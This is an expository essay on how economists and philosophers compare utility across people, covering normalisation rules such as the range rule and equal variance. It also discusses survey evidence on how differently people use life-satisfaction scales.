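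It is also unclear what the observer has to imagine. The legal scholar Matthew Adler pointed out in 2014 that someone born in 1980 cannot become a person who lived in the first century BC without ceasing to be who she is. He suggested that the observer should rank outcomes out of unreserved sympathy for the other person rather than imagine being that person. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, objects that if the observer always defers to the person's preferences, sympathy gives the same ranking as imagining being that person. If she may overrule them, Adler needs a theory of when she should, which Gandjour thinks he lacks. The observer's knowledge may also bias her, since a disability may look less serious in someone from an age without modern medicine. Hilary Greaves and the philosopher Harvey Lederman argued in 2018 that extended preferences are a poor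 basis for comparing well-being even if they make sense.

### Reading the weights off a social ranking

Mononen avoids extended preferences in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (*Social Choice and Welfare*, 2025). He finds that we can often recover the weights from the social ranking itself, as long as the ranking does not fully obey the axioms for gambles.

A well-known reason to relax them is fairness. Suppose giving the only dose of a medicine to Ann would be as good as giving it to Bob. If the social ranking obeys the independence axiom, tossing a coin for the dose is no better than giving it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is fairer because it gives both a chance. Mononen allows the social ranking to break the axiom when people's interests conflict, but requires it to hold otherwise.

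One ranking he allows mixes the utilitarian sum with maximin. For two people it could be *W* = ½ min(*u*₁, *u*₂) + ¼(*u*₁ + *u*₂), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. If whoever gets the medicine has utility 1 and the other has 0, giving it to Ann yields *W* = 0.25 and tossing the coin yields *W* = 0.5. A small gain to the worse-off person has weight 0.75 and the same gain to the other has weight 0.25, so the weight on Ann's gains falls when she overtakes Bob.

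We can see that change in the ranking, and it comes where the ranking treats Ann and Bob as equally well off. If we had doubled all of Ann's numbers by mistake, the change would come when her number was twice Bob's, and we would notice. Finding the change at two different levels lets us line up both the zeros and the units of their scales. With the utilitarian sum, the rate of exchange between Ann and Bob is the same everywhere, so there is no change to find. Mononen calls utilitarianism a "knife-edge case", the exception among the rankings he studies.

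The result is elegant, but it makes less observable than the paper's title suggests. The method recovers the comparisons built into a person's social ranking, and the evidence for them is that ranking. If Robbins's visitor ranked societies on the assumption that his caste feels everything ten times as strongly as others do, Mononen's method would correctly recover the factor of ten but give us no reason to agree with him. The method also applies only to rankings of a particular mathematical form, and Mononen leaves open whether it extends to others.

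The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that interpreting other people's behaviour already involves comparing them with ourselves, because we cannot interpret it without projecting some of our own beliefs and desires onto them. Ruth Weintraub replied that this projection only makes us give everybody a scale of the same length, and does not show how strong their preferences are. In 2011 Mauro Rossi tried to repair Davidson's argument with the principle that people would form the same preferences in the same circumstances.

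Gandjour doubts that this is enough, since Ann and Bob are usually in different circumstances. In his view, Rossi's principle then lets us compare only ratios, such as how much more Ann wants one thing than another relative to how much more Bob does, but a utilitarian needs to know whether Ann's gain makes up for Bob's loss. Gandjour sometimes goes too far, as when he suggests that gamble utilities give only an order of preferences. They also fix the relative sizes of the gaps between a person's utilities, as her choices between gambles reveal them. But he is right that we cannot deduce the "conversion ratios" that Harsanyi later proposed for putting everyone's utilities into a common unit from the utilities themselves.

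## Rules that put everyone's preferences on one scale

Choices between gambles determine Ann's scale except for its zero and its unit. A council could set the unit by applying one formula to everybody, for example by giving each person's best option 1 and worst option 0. Economists call this a normalisation. It needs no information beyond each person's own preferences, so it appeals to people who accept Robbins's objection and still want to add up utilities. But a person's unit also sets their weight in the total, so how much Ann counts relative to Bob depends on which formula the council chooses.

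### The range rule

Suppose the council has four options. The first two rows below give Ann's and Bob's gamble utilities, each on its own arbitrary scale. The range rule subtracts a person's lowest number from all their numbers, then divides the results by the difference between their highest and lowest numbers.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
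| Ann, rescaled | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Option B wins by 1.1 to 1.0, because Ann loses 0.9 of her range in the move from A to B, while Bob gains all of his. Multiplying Ann's original numbers by five no longer affects the result, because dividing by her range cancels the change.

Adding up utilities on this scale is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (*Relative Utilitarianism*, 1999) showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for preferences over gambles. Their main change was to drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that stops the social ranking from responding to how strong people's preferences are.

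Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, reach the same rule by a simpler proof. They require the social ranking to obey the axioms for gambles and to respect unanimous preferences, so by Harsanyi's theorem it is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and only the weights remain to be found. Suppose the only options are P, which is Ann's best and Bob's worst, and Q, which is Bob's best and Ann's worst. Swapping Ann's preferences with Bob's and then swapping the names of the two options restores the original preferences. A rule that ignores both who holds which preferences and what the options are called must therefore rank P and Q equal. On the 0-to-1 scales, P is worth Ann's weight and Q is worth Bob's, so the weights are equal. To extend this to longer lists of options, they also require that adding or removing an option not change the ranking of the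 others, as long as each person is indifferent between that option and some gamble over the others.

The proof depends on the swap, which assumes that Ann's and Bob's preferences are the only facts about them that matter. It would be equally valid for Rossi's two people, who make the same choices although one may want the best option ten times as intensely as the other. The proof therefore gives us a reason to use equal ranges if we have agreed to consider only preferences, but it gives us no reason to think that the two ranges represent equal amounts of feeling.

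### Which options set the scale

The range rule also needs a list of options, and its results can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 0 and 0, and Bob's are 4, 10 and 0. After rescaling, Ann has 1, 0 and 0 and Bob has 0.4, 1 and 0, so A wins by 1.4 to 1.0.

Now somebody adds an option D, which Ann rates −30 and Bob rates 0. Neither of them prefers D to any other option. Ann's range is now 40, so her rescaled numbers become 1 for A, 0.75 for B and C, and 0 for D. Bob's numbers for the first three options stay the same. Option B now wins by 1.75 to 1.4, although neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about A and B. Ann's preference for A over B used to take up her whole scale and now takes up a quarter of it. Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding dominated options affects this scaling, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out.

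This gives people an incentive to manipulate the list or their answers. Bob has a reason to propose D, and Ann to pretend she doesn't mind it. If she reports 0 for D instead of −30, A wins again by 1.4 to 1.0. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

Short lists of options cause a different problem. With only two options, everyone gives 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other, so the range rule becomes a majority vote, and the car park still beats the green space by 51 to 49. A resident with the faintest preference counts as much as one with the strongest, and only a resident who is exactly indifferent has no effect.

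The majority cycle among Ann, Bob and Cara also returns if the council compares their three options two at a time. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that every rule that rescales people's utilities by a statistic of the options currently on offer can produce such a cycle.

The usual remedy is to scale over all the options that could arise. Peitler and Schlag illustrate it with an example from the economist David Pearce, in which we choose between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. Under *x*, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under *y*, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's scale covers only *x* and *y*, *x* wins four to one. If the scales also cover outcomes in which one of the other children dies, one toy takes up a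 tiny part of each child's scale and death takes up nearly all of it, so *y* wins easily.

Peitler and Schlag give a separate justification for each way of scaling. If we keep independence but let the ranking depend on which options are available, we get the rule that scales over those options. If we weaken independence but keep the ranking of any two options fixed whatever else is available, we get Dhillon and Mertens's rule, which scales over all possible options.

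The second rule still requires somebody to decide which outcomes are possible. Peitler and Schlag apply it to a firm with no production costs that can charge students 20 dollars and adults 35, or charge everyone 30. Adding up consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond the price, favours the single price by 82,500 dollars to 71,250. They then scale each group's surplus from 0, at a price so high that nobody buys, to 1, at a price of zero. Switching from separate prices to the single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33, so the range rule favours separate prices if the groups are equally large. It favours the single price only if students make up less than about 29 per cent of the buyers. Ruling out prices below 10 dollars would lower that threshold to about 24 per cent, even though nobody had proposed charging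 so little.

Scaling over everything imaginable avoids this choice, but it makes people's influence depend on how they feel about extreme outcomes. If Ann dreads the worst fate she can imagine much more than Bob dreads his, relative to their other preferences, then her ordinary preferences take up less of her scale, and she has less influence over what happens to the plot.

### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that the range rule depends only on a person's best and worst options. They would instead give everyone's utilities the same variance by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the utilities typically lie from their average. In the first example, Ann's standard deviation is 4.21 and Bob's is 5. The table below also subtracts each person's average, which does not affect the ranking.

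| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, rescaled | 1.72 | −0.42 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Bob, rescaled | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.35 | −1.65 |

Now A wins by 0.72 to 0.58. Bob considers two of the options good and two bad, so most choices among the four matter a lot to him. Ann cares about little except A. Equal variance therefore gives her whole range about 1.19 times the weight of Bob's, and A wins whenever that ratio is above 1.11.

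Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but comparing the stakes of two theories is formally the same problem as comparing the strength of two people's preferences. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. The range rule counts the lie as being as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so under the rule she should not lie. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it puts almost every option at one end of its scale or the other, much as Bob does.

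Other statistics could serve as the unit. Sen argued in 1970 that the range rule was no fairer than a rule that gives each person's worst option 0 and makes that person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we should not equalise the gap between the best option and the average. Each choice gives Ann a different weight in the first example.

| What the rule makes equal | Weight of Ann's range if Bob's is 1 | Winner |
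|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best option and the average | 0.69 | B |
| Range | 1.00 | B |
| Standard deviation | 1.19 | A |
| Average gap between two options | 1.29 | A |
| Average distance from the median option | 1.82 | A |
| Gap between the average and the worst option (equivalent to Sen's rule) | 1.82 | A |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues test these rules against a principle of equal say. One test uses people whose preferences are mirror images. Suppose one person rates four options 10, 0, 0 and 0, and another rates them 10, 10, 10 and 0. Sen's rule gives the first person's range three times the weight of the second's, and Sepielli's rule does the reverse. It is hard to see why a person with one wonderful option should count for more or less than a person with one terrible option, so this is a good reason to reject both rules.

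They also give two formal arguments for equal variance. In the first, everyone starts by rating all the options the same, then moves their ratings an equal distance from that starting point. If this is ordinary straight-line distance, everyone's ratings end up with equal variance. The second argument assumes ignorance about what everyone else will want. A small increase in a person's weight should then improve the result by the same expected amount for every person, measured on that person's own scale. Only equal variance achieves this.

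The first argument depends on how we measure distance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural but admit that it is not obviously correct. Adding up the absolute changes instead gives the rule based on the median, and counting only the largest change gives the range rule again. The second argument also depends on its assumptions, because equalising only a person's chance of being decisive leads to a rule based on the average gap between two options. Equal variance is the only rule that both arguments can support, which is a point in its favour, though *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator on this research, describes the work as having failed "in a certain sense".

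Unlike the range rule, equal variance can pick a different winner when an option is listed twice. If the council lists A under two names, the standard deviations become 4.75 for Ann and 4.90 for Bob, so her range counts only 1.03 times as much as his, and B wins. Equal variance therefore requires a way to weight the options in the average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting each set of options by the probability, before any evidence comes in, of facing it. They concede that people would often have little idea where an option falls among all those they might ever face, and they defend the rule as an account of what is right rather than as a procedure to follow. Scaling over the current list is easier, but then adding the hopeless option D to the second example changes the winner from A to B under equal variance too.

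### Counting noticeable steps

In 1881 Edgeworth proposed a unit that does not depend on the list of options, writing that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz applied the idea to voting in 1952, assuming that each person can distinguish only a limited number of levels and that a move of one level should count the same for everyone. Ng developed his version in 1975.

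Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, explain how ordinary choices could reveal these steps. They rely on a point the psychologist Duncan Luce made in 1956. Nobody can taste one grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a person is indifferent between no grains and one, between one and two, and so on, but not between none and a thousand. In Luce's model, people prefer one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold, their just noticeable difference. Psychologists usually set this at the difference a person detects three times out of four.

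Suppose Ann can distinguish ten steps between the car park and the park, and Bob can distinguish four. Multiplying Ann's utilities by five also multiplies her threshold by five, so she still has ten steps. Counting a step as the same size for everyone gives Ann's preference two and a half times the weight of Bob's.

Argenziano and Gilboa derive this rule from a condition they call Consistency. If a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person does. Society therefore also has a threshold, and a change in Ann's situation alone must exceed it exactly when Ann notices the change. A gain of one step for either Ann or Bob must then equal one step on the social scale. If Ann gains three steps and Bob loses two, the social total rises by one.

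The words "and only then" determine the weights. Without them, society could prefer a change in Ann's favour before she could notice it, which would amount to giving her a larger weight. Argenziano and Gilboa think it reasonable that society should be no more sensitive to Ann's situation than she is. They prefer Consistency to Ng's condition, under which society should adopt a change if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody objects. Ng's condition would allow us to take one cent from Bob, who does not notice, and give it to Ann, who does. Argenziano and Gilboa think this feels like deception.

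The method gives sensible results in several everyday cases. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while another driver may not. An extra dollar makes a noticeable difference to a starving person but not to someone who spends 500 dollars a day, so the method supports progressive taxation without assuming that the two have similar feelings.

It gives a less welcome result when a connoisseur and somebody who can barely tell wines apart have two bottles to share, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur gets the better bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that people can learn to appreciate wine, so over a longer period it may be worth giving some of the good wine to the beginner. This reply helps only if the beginner would learn. A deeper problem is that a connoisseur may detect tiny differences between wines without caring much which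 one is served. Noticing and caring usually go together for the same person and the same good, but some people perceive more sharply than others for reasons unrelated to what matters to them.

The choice of threshold may also matter. Suppose the smallest difference Ann detects three times out of four is 1 on her scale, and the smallest Bob detects that often is 2 on his. Ann then has twice Bob's weight. If the threshold is nine times out of ten instead, and the figures become 3 and 4, her weight falls to one and a third times his. Argenziano and Gilboa mention that economists could use a series of thresholds, but this would need further axioms to connect them.

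Argenziano and Gilboa claim that consumers' choices are enough to compare strengths of preference. The choices would let us count each person's steps, which is more than economists had thought possible. But treating a step of Ann's as equal to a step of Bob's is an additional assumption, as they acknowledge when they adopt Consistency.

### A change that raises everyone's utility equally

We could compare the two home-made thermometers by putting both in the same water and warming it. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a change that could do the same for utility. They call people's utilities comparable if there is one kind of change that, whether made in a larger or smaller amount, raises everyone's utility equally. In the simplest case, each person's utility is the amount they have of one good plus some value for everything else, so giving everyone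 one more unit of that good raises every utility by 1. When no such good exists, a more abstract change can take its place.

Suppose a fund will pay Ann and Bob the same prize of 0, 50 or 100 dollars. We give 0 dollars a utility of 0 and 100 dollars a utility of 1 for both of them, and 50 dollars is worth 0.7 to Ann and 0.4 to Bob. At least three kinds of change could serve as the common unit:

- We move some probability from the prize of 0 to the prize of 100. Moving 0.1 raises both utilities by 0.1, so Ann's and Bob's numbers are already in the same unit. This is the range rule.
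- We move some probability from the prize of 0 to the prize of 50. Moving 0.1 raises Ann's utility by 0.07 and Bob's by 0.04, so to make the steps equal we must multiply Bob's numbers by 1.75. This gives another of Harsanyi's weighted sums.
- We raise the probabilities of 50 and 100 by the same proportion. Raising both by a tenth multiplies each person's expected utility by 1.1, which adds the same amount to its logarithm. Adding up logarithms ranks gambles by the product of people's utilities, known as the Nash product.

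The choice of unit matters if the fund has to choose between 50 dollars for certain and a 54 per cent chance of 100.

| Common unit | 50 dollars for certain | 54 per cent chance of 100 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 100 dollars | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.10 | 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08 | Certainty |
| Chance of 50 dollars | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.77 + 1.35 = 2.12 | Gamble |
| Proportional increase | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.280 | 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.292 | Gamble |

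Caradonna and Raines prove that if there are enough people and their preferences over gambles vary enough, the only possibilities are essentially Harsanyi's sums (which include the range rule as a special case), the Nash product, and mixtures of the two that add a constant to each utility before multiplying. They also confirm that, for utilities comparable in this sense, adding them up is still the only rule that treats people alike and meets Arrow's other conditions.

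The result rules out nearly every other way of turning preferences over gambles into numbers. Economists can also use it to detect inconsistent measures. In an example with three households and two taxes that raise the same revenue, Caradonna and Raines find that adding up comparable utilities favours one tax, while adding up the money each household would need to be equally well off at fixed prices favours the other. Those sums of money have no common unit.

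With only two people, however, the definition excludes very little, because almost any pair of scales for Ann and Bob would have some change that raises both equally. If the council can choose only between the park and the car park, and Ann and Bob prefer different options, they have no common unit, because neither option could please both of them.

Caradonna and Raines say that a common unit justifies a planner in treating utility differences as comparable, and that choosing among several possible units takes further economic or moral reasons. They do not claim that the numbers measure what people feel. The comparison with the thermometers therefore holds only in part. Both thermometers respond to the same rise in temperature when we warm the water, but when we move a tenth of the probability from 0 to 100 dollars, Ann's and Bob's utilities rise equally only because we chose to count the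 change that way. We could equally well have used the 50-dollar prize.

### Measurement or fair treatment

Hausman argued in a 1995 article, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, that the range rule is the only option if people are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. On this theory, utility is just a number for how high an outcome stands in a person's ranking. If Ann and Bob both have the worst outcome in their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so they are equally badly off. If both have the best outcome, both have their preferences fully satisfied, so they are equally well off. Anyone who still thinks Ann is better off than Bob must have something other than preference satisfaction in mind, such as pleasure. Both scales must therefore have the same ends, and gambles determine the points in between. Hausman's scale covers everything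 a person has ever conceived of, and his argument does not appeal to fairness.

He then used the rule to argue against the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction. Suppose Ann and Bob live in identical houses. Ann can imagine palaces, so her house scores 0.3 on her scale. Bob can imagine nothing better than a slightly larger kitchen, so his house scores 0.9. By the range rule Bob is far better off, even though their lives may differ only in what they can picture. Hausman concluded that if this is the only way to compare people's preference satisfaction, well-being must be something else. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla 2009) adds the case of two people who each have the outcome they would choose above all others, although one is depressed and the other is happy. The range rule counts them as equally well off.

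Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a note that borrows Hausman's title, rejects his arguments that only the range rule will do. She adds that if a theory of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, other plausible theories may fail too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say in a footnote that their own rules show the range rule is not the only one available.

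Their footnote does not seem to answer Hausman on his own terms. Under equal variance, Ann's best option in the first example scores 1.72 and Bob's scores 1, so Ann would be better off than Bob when both are fully satisfied. Someone who thinks well-being is only preference satisfaction cannot explain how. Equal variance can still be used to compare strengths of preference, which are not the same as degrees of satisfaction, since two people can both have everything they want even if one wanted it far more. But then Hausman's argument does not support the range rule either, because two people can be equally satisfied at the top and bottom of their scales without preferring the top to the bottom equally strongly.

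Many defenders of these rules do not need them to measure how strong people's preferences are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three claims that someone might make for a rule. The first is that it describes how people's utilities really compare. The second is that it deliberately departs from the true comparison, for instance to stop one person with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything. The third is that there is no true comparison and the rule is a fair way to reach agreement, as when voters score candidates from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take no position on which is correct, and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how moral theories really compare.

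*Rational Bargaining* (2026) defends the range rule as a fair solution for people who have to agree on a joint plan. It combines standard conditions from bargaining theory with two conditions on how a fair solution should handle lotteries, and shows that only relative utilitarianism meets them all.

Robbins's objection does not apply to the fairness defence, because a council that chooses to treat everyone's range as equal makes no claim about anyone's mind. But if the council then picks B by 1.1 to 1.0, it can defend the choice only as treating Ann and Bob alike, not as showing that Bob wanted B more than Ann wanted A. The council has therefore not assessed the claims of people who came to it because they cared more than their neighbours.

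Fairness also doesn't settle which rule to use, since equal ranges, equal variances and equal numbers of votes all give people an equal say. In the first example, Ann would do better under equal variance and Bob under the range rule, and each could defend the rule that favours them as the fair one. A council that wants to rely on fairness should therefore choose its rule, and the set of options that fixes the scale, before it learns anyone's ratings.

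## What surveys show about how differently people use a scale

We could also ask people how satisfied they are. Many surveys include a question like "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Economists have studied such answers, known as subjective well-being data, for over fifty years, and use them to estimate how much unemployment, pollution or extra income matters to people. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to judging public spending, explains how to turn these estimates into costs and benefits.

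Robbins thought that asking two people which of them was more satisfied would settle nothing, because each might claim to be. A survey avoids that quarrel, since each person rates only their own life and the researcher compares the numbers. Suppose Ann answers 7 and Bob answers 5. The park would raise Ann's answer to 8, and the car park would raise Bob's to 7. The council might conclude that Bob is worse off than Ann and that he would gain twice as much from getting his way. It would be making three assumptions:

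- Equal steps: the move from 3 to 4 stands for the same change in satisfaction as the move from 7 to 8.
- The same use of the scale by different people: a 7 from Ann means the same as a 7 from Bob.
- Stable use over time: a 7 from Ann this year means the same as a 7 from her last year.

If Ann and Bob use the scale in the same way, the council can tell that Bob is worse off. To tell that he would gain more, it also needs the steps on the scale to be equal in size, because he and Ann start from different points. When researchers measure a gain by asking the same person before and after a change, it matters that the person uses the scale the same way both times.

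All three assumptions look doubtful when people explain how they answer. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues interviewed 100 UK residents for *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*. They agree with earlier researchers that the question is a valid measure, but many interviewees did not use the top of the scale, and few described their own use of it as linear. Major shocks also seemed to change what the numbers meant to people. Interviews cannot easily show how large these differences are, so other researchers have tried to measure them.

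### Rating the darkness of a circle

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, used what they call calibration questions, which ask people to rate things that are the same for everyone. One screen showed three grey circles, and people rated how dark each was on a scale from 0 to 100. If you rate a circle 40 and I rate it 60, we probably see the same grey and use the numbers differently.

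Each person answered 18 calibration questions. Nine used pictures and asked about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of a region on an invented continent. The other nine described a situation and asked people to imagine it as part of their own life, then rate, for example, how good their memory would be. People also rated 33 aspects of their actual well-being. The respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 3,358 passed the quality checks.

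People who gave the pictures higher numbers also tended to give their own lives higher numbers, and people who spread out their answers about the pictures tended to do the same when rating themselves. Both correlations were only 0.12, but the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with well-being, so even a weak link suggests that people's habits with numbers affect their answers. The correlations were much stronger for the described situations, at 0.39 and 0.46, but this may be partly because people filled in missing details from their own lives.

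When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one group's average answers against another's, the points fell close to a straight line. They therefore describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. The *shifter* is how far above or below the average respondent a person places their answers, and the *stretcher* is how widely the person spreads them. Together they work like the *b* and *a* in *au* + *b*:

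answer = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common score − 60)

The common score is the number that the average respondent would give in the same situation. People in this sample stretch their answers around a point of roughly 60. The average stretcher is 1, and about 95 per cent of stretchers fall between 0.4 and 1.6. The shifter has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Age, income, education and other characteristics explain only 7 per cent of the variation in shifters and 14 per cent of the variation in stretchers, so most of the variation is among people with similar measured characteristics.

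### Correcting a 7 and a 5

Suppose Ann and Bob also rate three circles, on a scale from 0 to 10 with its centre at 6.

| | Light circle | Medium circle | Dark circle | Own life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average respondent | 4 | 6 | 8 | |
| Ann | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Bob | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

Ann's answers cover half as much of the scale as the average respondent's, so her stretcher is 0.5. Bob's is 1.5. Ann says 7 where the average respondent would say 8, so her common score is 8. Bob's answer is one point below the centre, which equals two thirds of a point on the common scale, so his common score is about 5.3.

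After the correction, Bob is still worse off than Ann, but her gain is now larger than his. Her move from 7 to 8 is worth 2 points on the common scale, and his move from 5 to 7 is worth 1.3. In the raw answers, his gain was twice hers.

The shifter matters for comparing how well off Ann and Bob are. If Ann had rated every circle one and a half points higher, her 7 would correspond to a common score of 5, and she would be slightly worse off than Bob. Her gain would still be 2 points, because moving all her answers up by the same amount doesn't change the distance between them.

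But a council could not safely do this for real neighbours. Even with 18 calibration questions, the estimate of a person's stretcher is typically off by about 0.27 (one standard error). If Ann's measured stretcher is 0.5, her true one could easily be 0.23 or 0.77, and her gain could be worth 1.3 to 4.3 points. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting individual answers and correct only statistics for whole groups.

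### What the correction changes

Correcting for differences in scale use barely changed some standard results. These were Benjamin and colleagues' estimates of how life satisfaction varies with income, employment, marriage, religion and other characteristics. The correction did change several of their estimates for freedom from anxiety. The average answer about life satisfaction is near 70 out of 100, and different groups use that part of the scale in much the same way, but their use differs more near 55, the average answer about anxiety.

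Estimates of inequality change much more. The variance of people's well-being falls by more than half after the correction, though about four fifths of that drop comes from removing random error in the answers and only a fifth from correcting for differences in scale use. People with large stretchers also count for more in raw averages, because the same change in their lives moves the average more, as happened with Ann when we multiplied her numbers by five.

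To check the method, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in feet and inches. With both measures standardised, a perfect match would give a slope of 1. The correction raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. This is good evidence that the shifter and stretcher capture real differences in how people use numbers.

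The method also partly tests whether people use the scale consistently over time. Some respondents answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later. About 89 per cent of the variation in stretchers persisted, but only 55 per cent of the variation in shifters. Researchers often compare people with their own earlier answers, which removes any lasting difference in shifters but not in stretchers. This comparison also fails when people change how they use the scale. After a bereavement or a serious illness, for example, people's reported satisfaction often partly recovers. This may be because they feel better, or because they now give a 7 to a different level of satisfaction.

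The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the paper in November 2025, both scoring it 95 out of 100. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1*, called it a major methodological innovation but wanted "more diverse and reliable samples" and a comparison with existing methods. The criticism of the sample is fair, since about 63 per cent of the respondents had a university degree, against 35 per cent of American adults, and nearly two fifths of those who completed the survey and its background questions failed the quality checks. Removing careless answers makes the estimates cleaner, but ordinary surveys contain such answers too.

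Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2*, called the paper extraordinary. His main doubt was how well the correction works with only two or three calibration questions, the most that large surveys have room for. He suspects the space required is also why an older method, in which people rate the lives of invented characters, has not caught on in twenty years. Benjamin and colleagues replied that they would consider how few questions are enough. They are preparing a revised version that adds a large representative sample from the Understanding America Study, a long-running survey panel.

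### Whether the steps are equal

Benjamin and colleagues compared people with one another. They did not test whether the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 7 to 8, and if everyone's steps were unequal in the same way, they could not have detected this with their method. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested directly whether the steps are equal in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, first released in 2025, with 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. After answering the life satisfaction question, each person saw a line with 0 and 10 fixed at the ends, where the numbers in between were placed at random, and moved those numbers until the distances matched how they had understood the scale.

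Kaiser and Lepinteur score each arrangement of steps from 0, for perfectly equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole distance. After excluding people who failed their checks and adjusting for those who made little effort, they found an average score of 0.17. On a scale from 0 to 10, this means steps typically differ from the average step by about half its size. About 36 per cent of people said they had meant the steps to be equal, roughly another third scored below 0.2, and very few scored above 0.5. Three other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. The interviews fit these results reasonably well, since people who use a scale unevenly may depart only moderately from equal steps.

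Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers in leading economics journals. Most of the papers were about well-being, and the rest used similar scales for things like trust and attitudes to risk. For each estimate, they looked for the least uneven spacing between the answers that would reverse its sign, so that something that seemed to raise satisfaction would seem to lower it.

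If we allow any spacing that keeps the answers in order, we can reverse about 60 per cent of the signs in the well-being papers. With spacing as uneven as people's actual scales, which Kaiser and Lepinteur give an unevenness score of up to 0.2, we can reverse about 25 per cent. Most of these estimates were already weak. Hardly any of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level reverse under plausible spacing, but about 85 per cent of those with a *p*-value between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose their significance.

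### Why relative sizes matter more than signs

The relative sizes of effects are much less reliable. Suppose that Ann and Bob use the scale identically, and that a policy would raise her from 3 to 4 and lower him from 8 to 7. If the steps are equal, her gain and his loss cancel out. If the lower step is 1.5 times the average size and the upper step is half the average, her gain is three times his loss. If the step sizes are reversed, her gain is a third of his loss. Ann gains and Bob loses in all three cases, so the council needs to know the ratio of her gain to his loss to choose.

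Researchers face the same problem when they use surveys to put a price on misfortune. Kaiser and Lepinteur used 1.2 million answers from American surveys to estimate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. For someone on the median income of 54,000 dollars, the amount is about 226,000 dollars a year if the steps between points on the scale are equal. If the steps are unequal, within plausible limits, it could be from 186,000 to 312,000 dollars. Unemployment is bad for people throughout that range, but a government weighing a jobs programme against a tax cut could reach different decisions depending on which figure it used.

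Differences between people add to this. Two people with stretchers of 0.4 and 1.6 can report the same gain when one's actual gain is four times the other's. Under Sen's rule for rough comparisons, a council that knew only their answers could approve a policy if the reported gain was more than four times the reported loss. Surveys are more useful for comparing large groups, because a group's average stretcher is usually much closer to 1 than an individual's.

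### Rounding to the bottom, middle and top

Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, shows that some respondents simplify the scale by considering only its lowest, middle and highest numbers. He calls this focal value rounding, and finds it more common among people with less education and, to a smaller extent, people with lower incomes.

Rounding can even put people in the wrong order. Suppose Bob would say 8 if he used the whole scale but rounds up to 10, while Ann uses the whole scale and says 9. Bob's number is higher although Ann is more satisfied. Barrington-Leigh cites an earlier study in which people who rated their lives 10 had lower incomes and less education than people who rated them 9. Rounding would explain this, although the researchers who noticed it suggested another reason.

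Rounded answers may also explain why education seems to do so little for life satisfaction once researchers take income into account. Barrington-Leigh built a statistical model that estimates how many people round and what they would have answered otherwise. Correcting for rounding overturned some findings that extra schooling made people less satisfied, and it also raised the estimated benefit of income.

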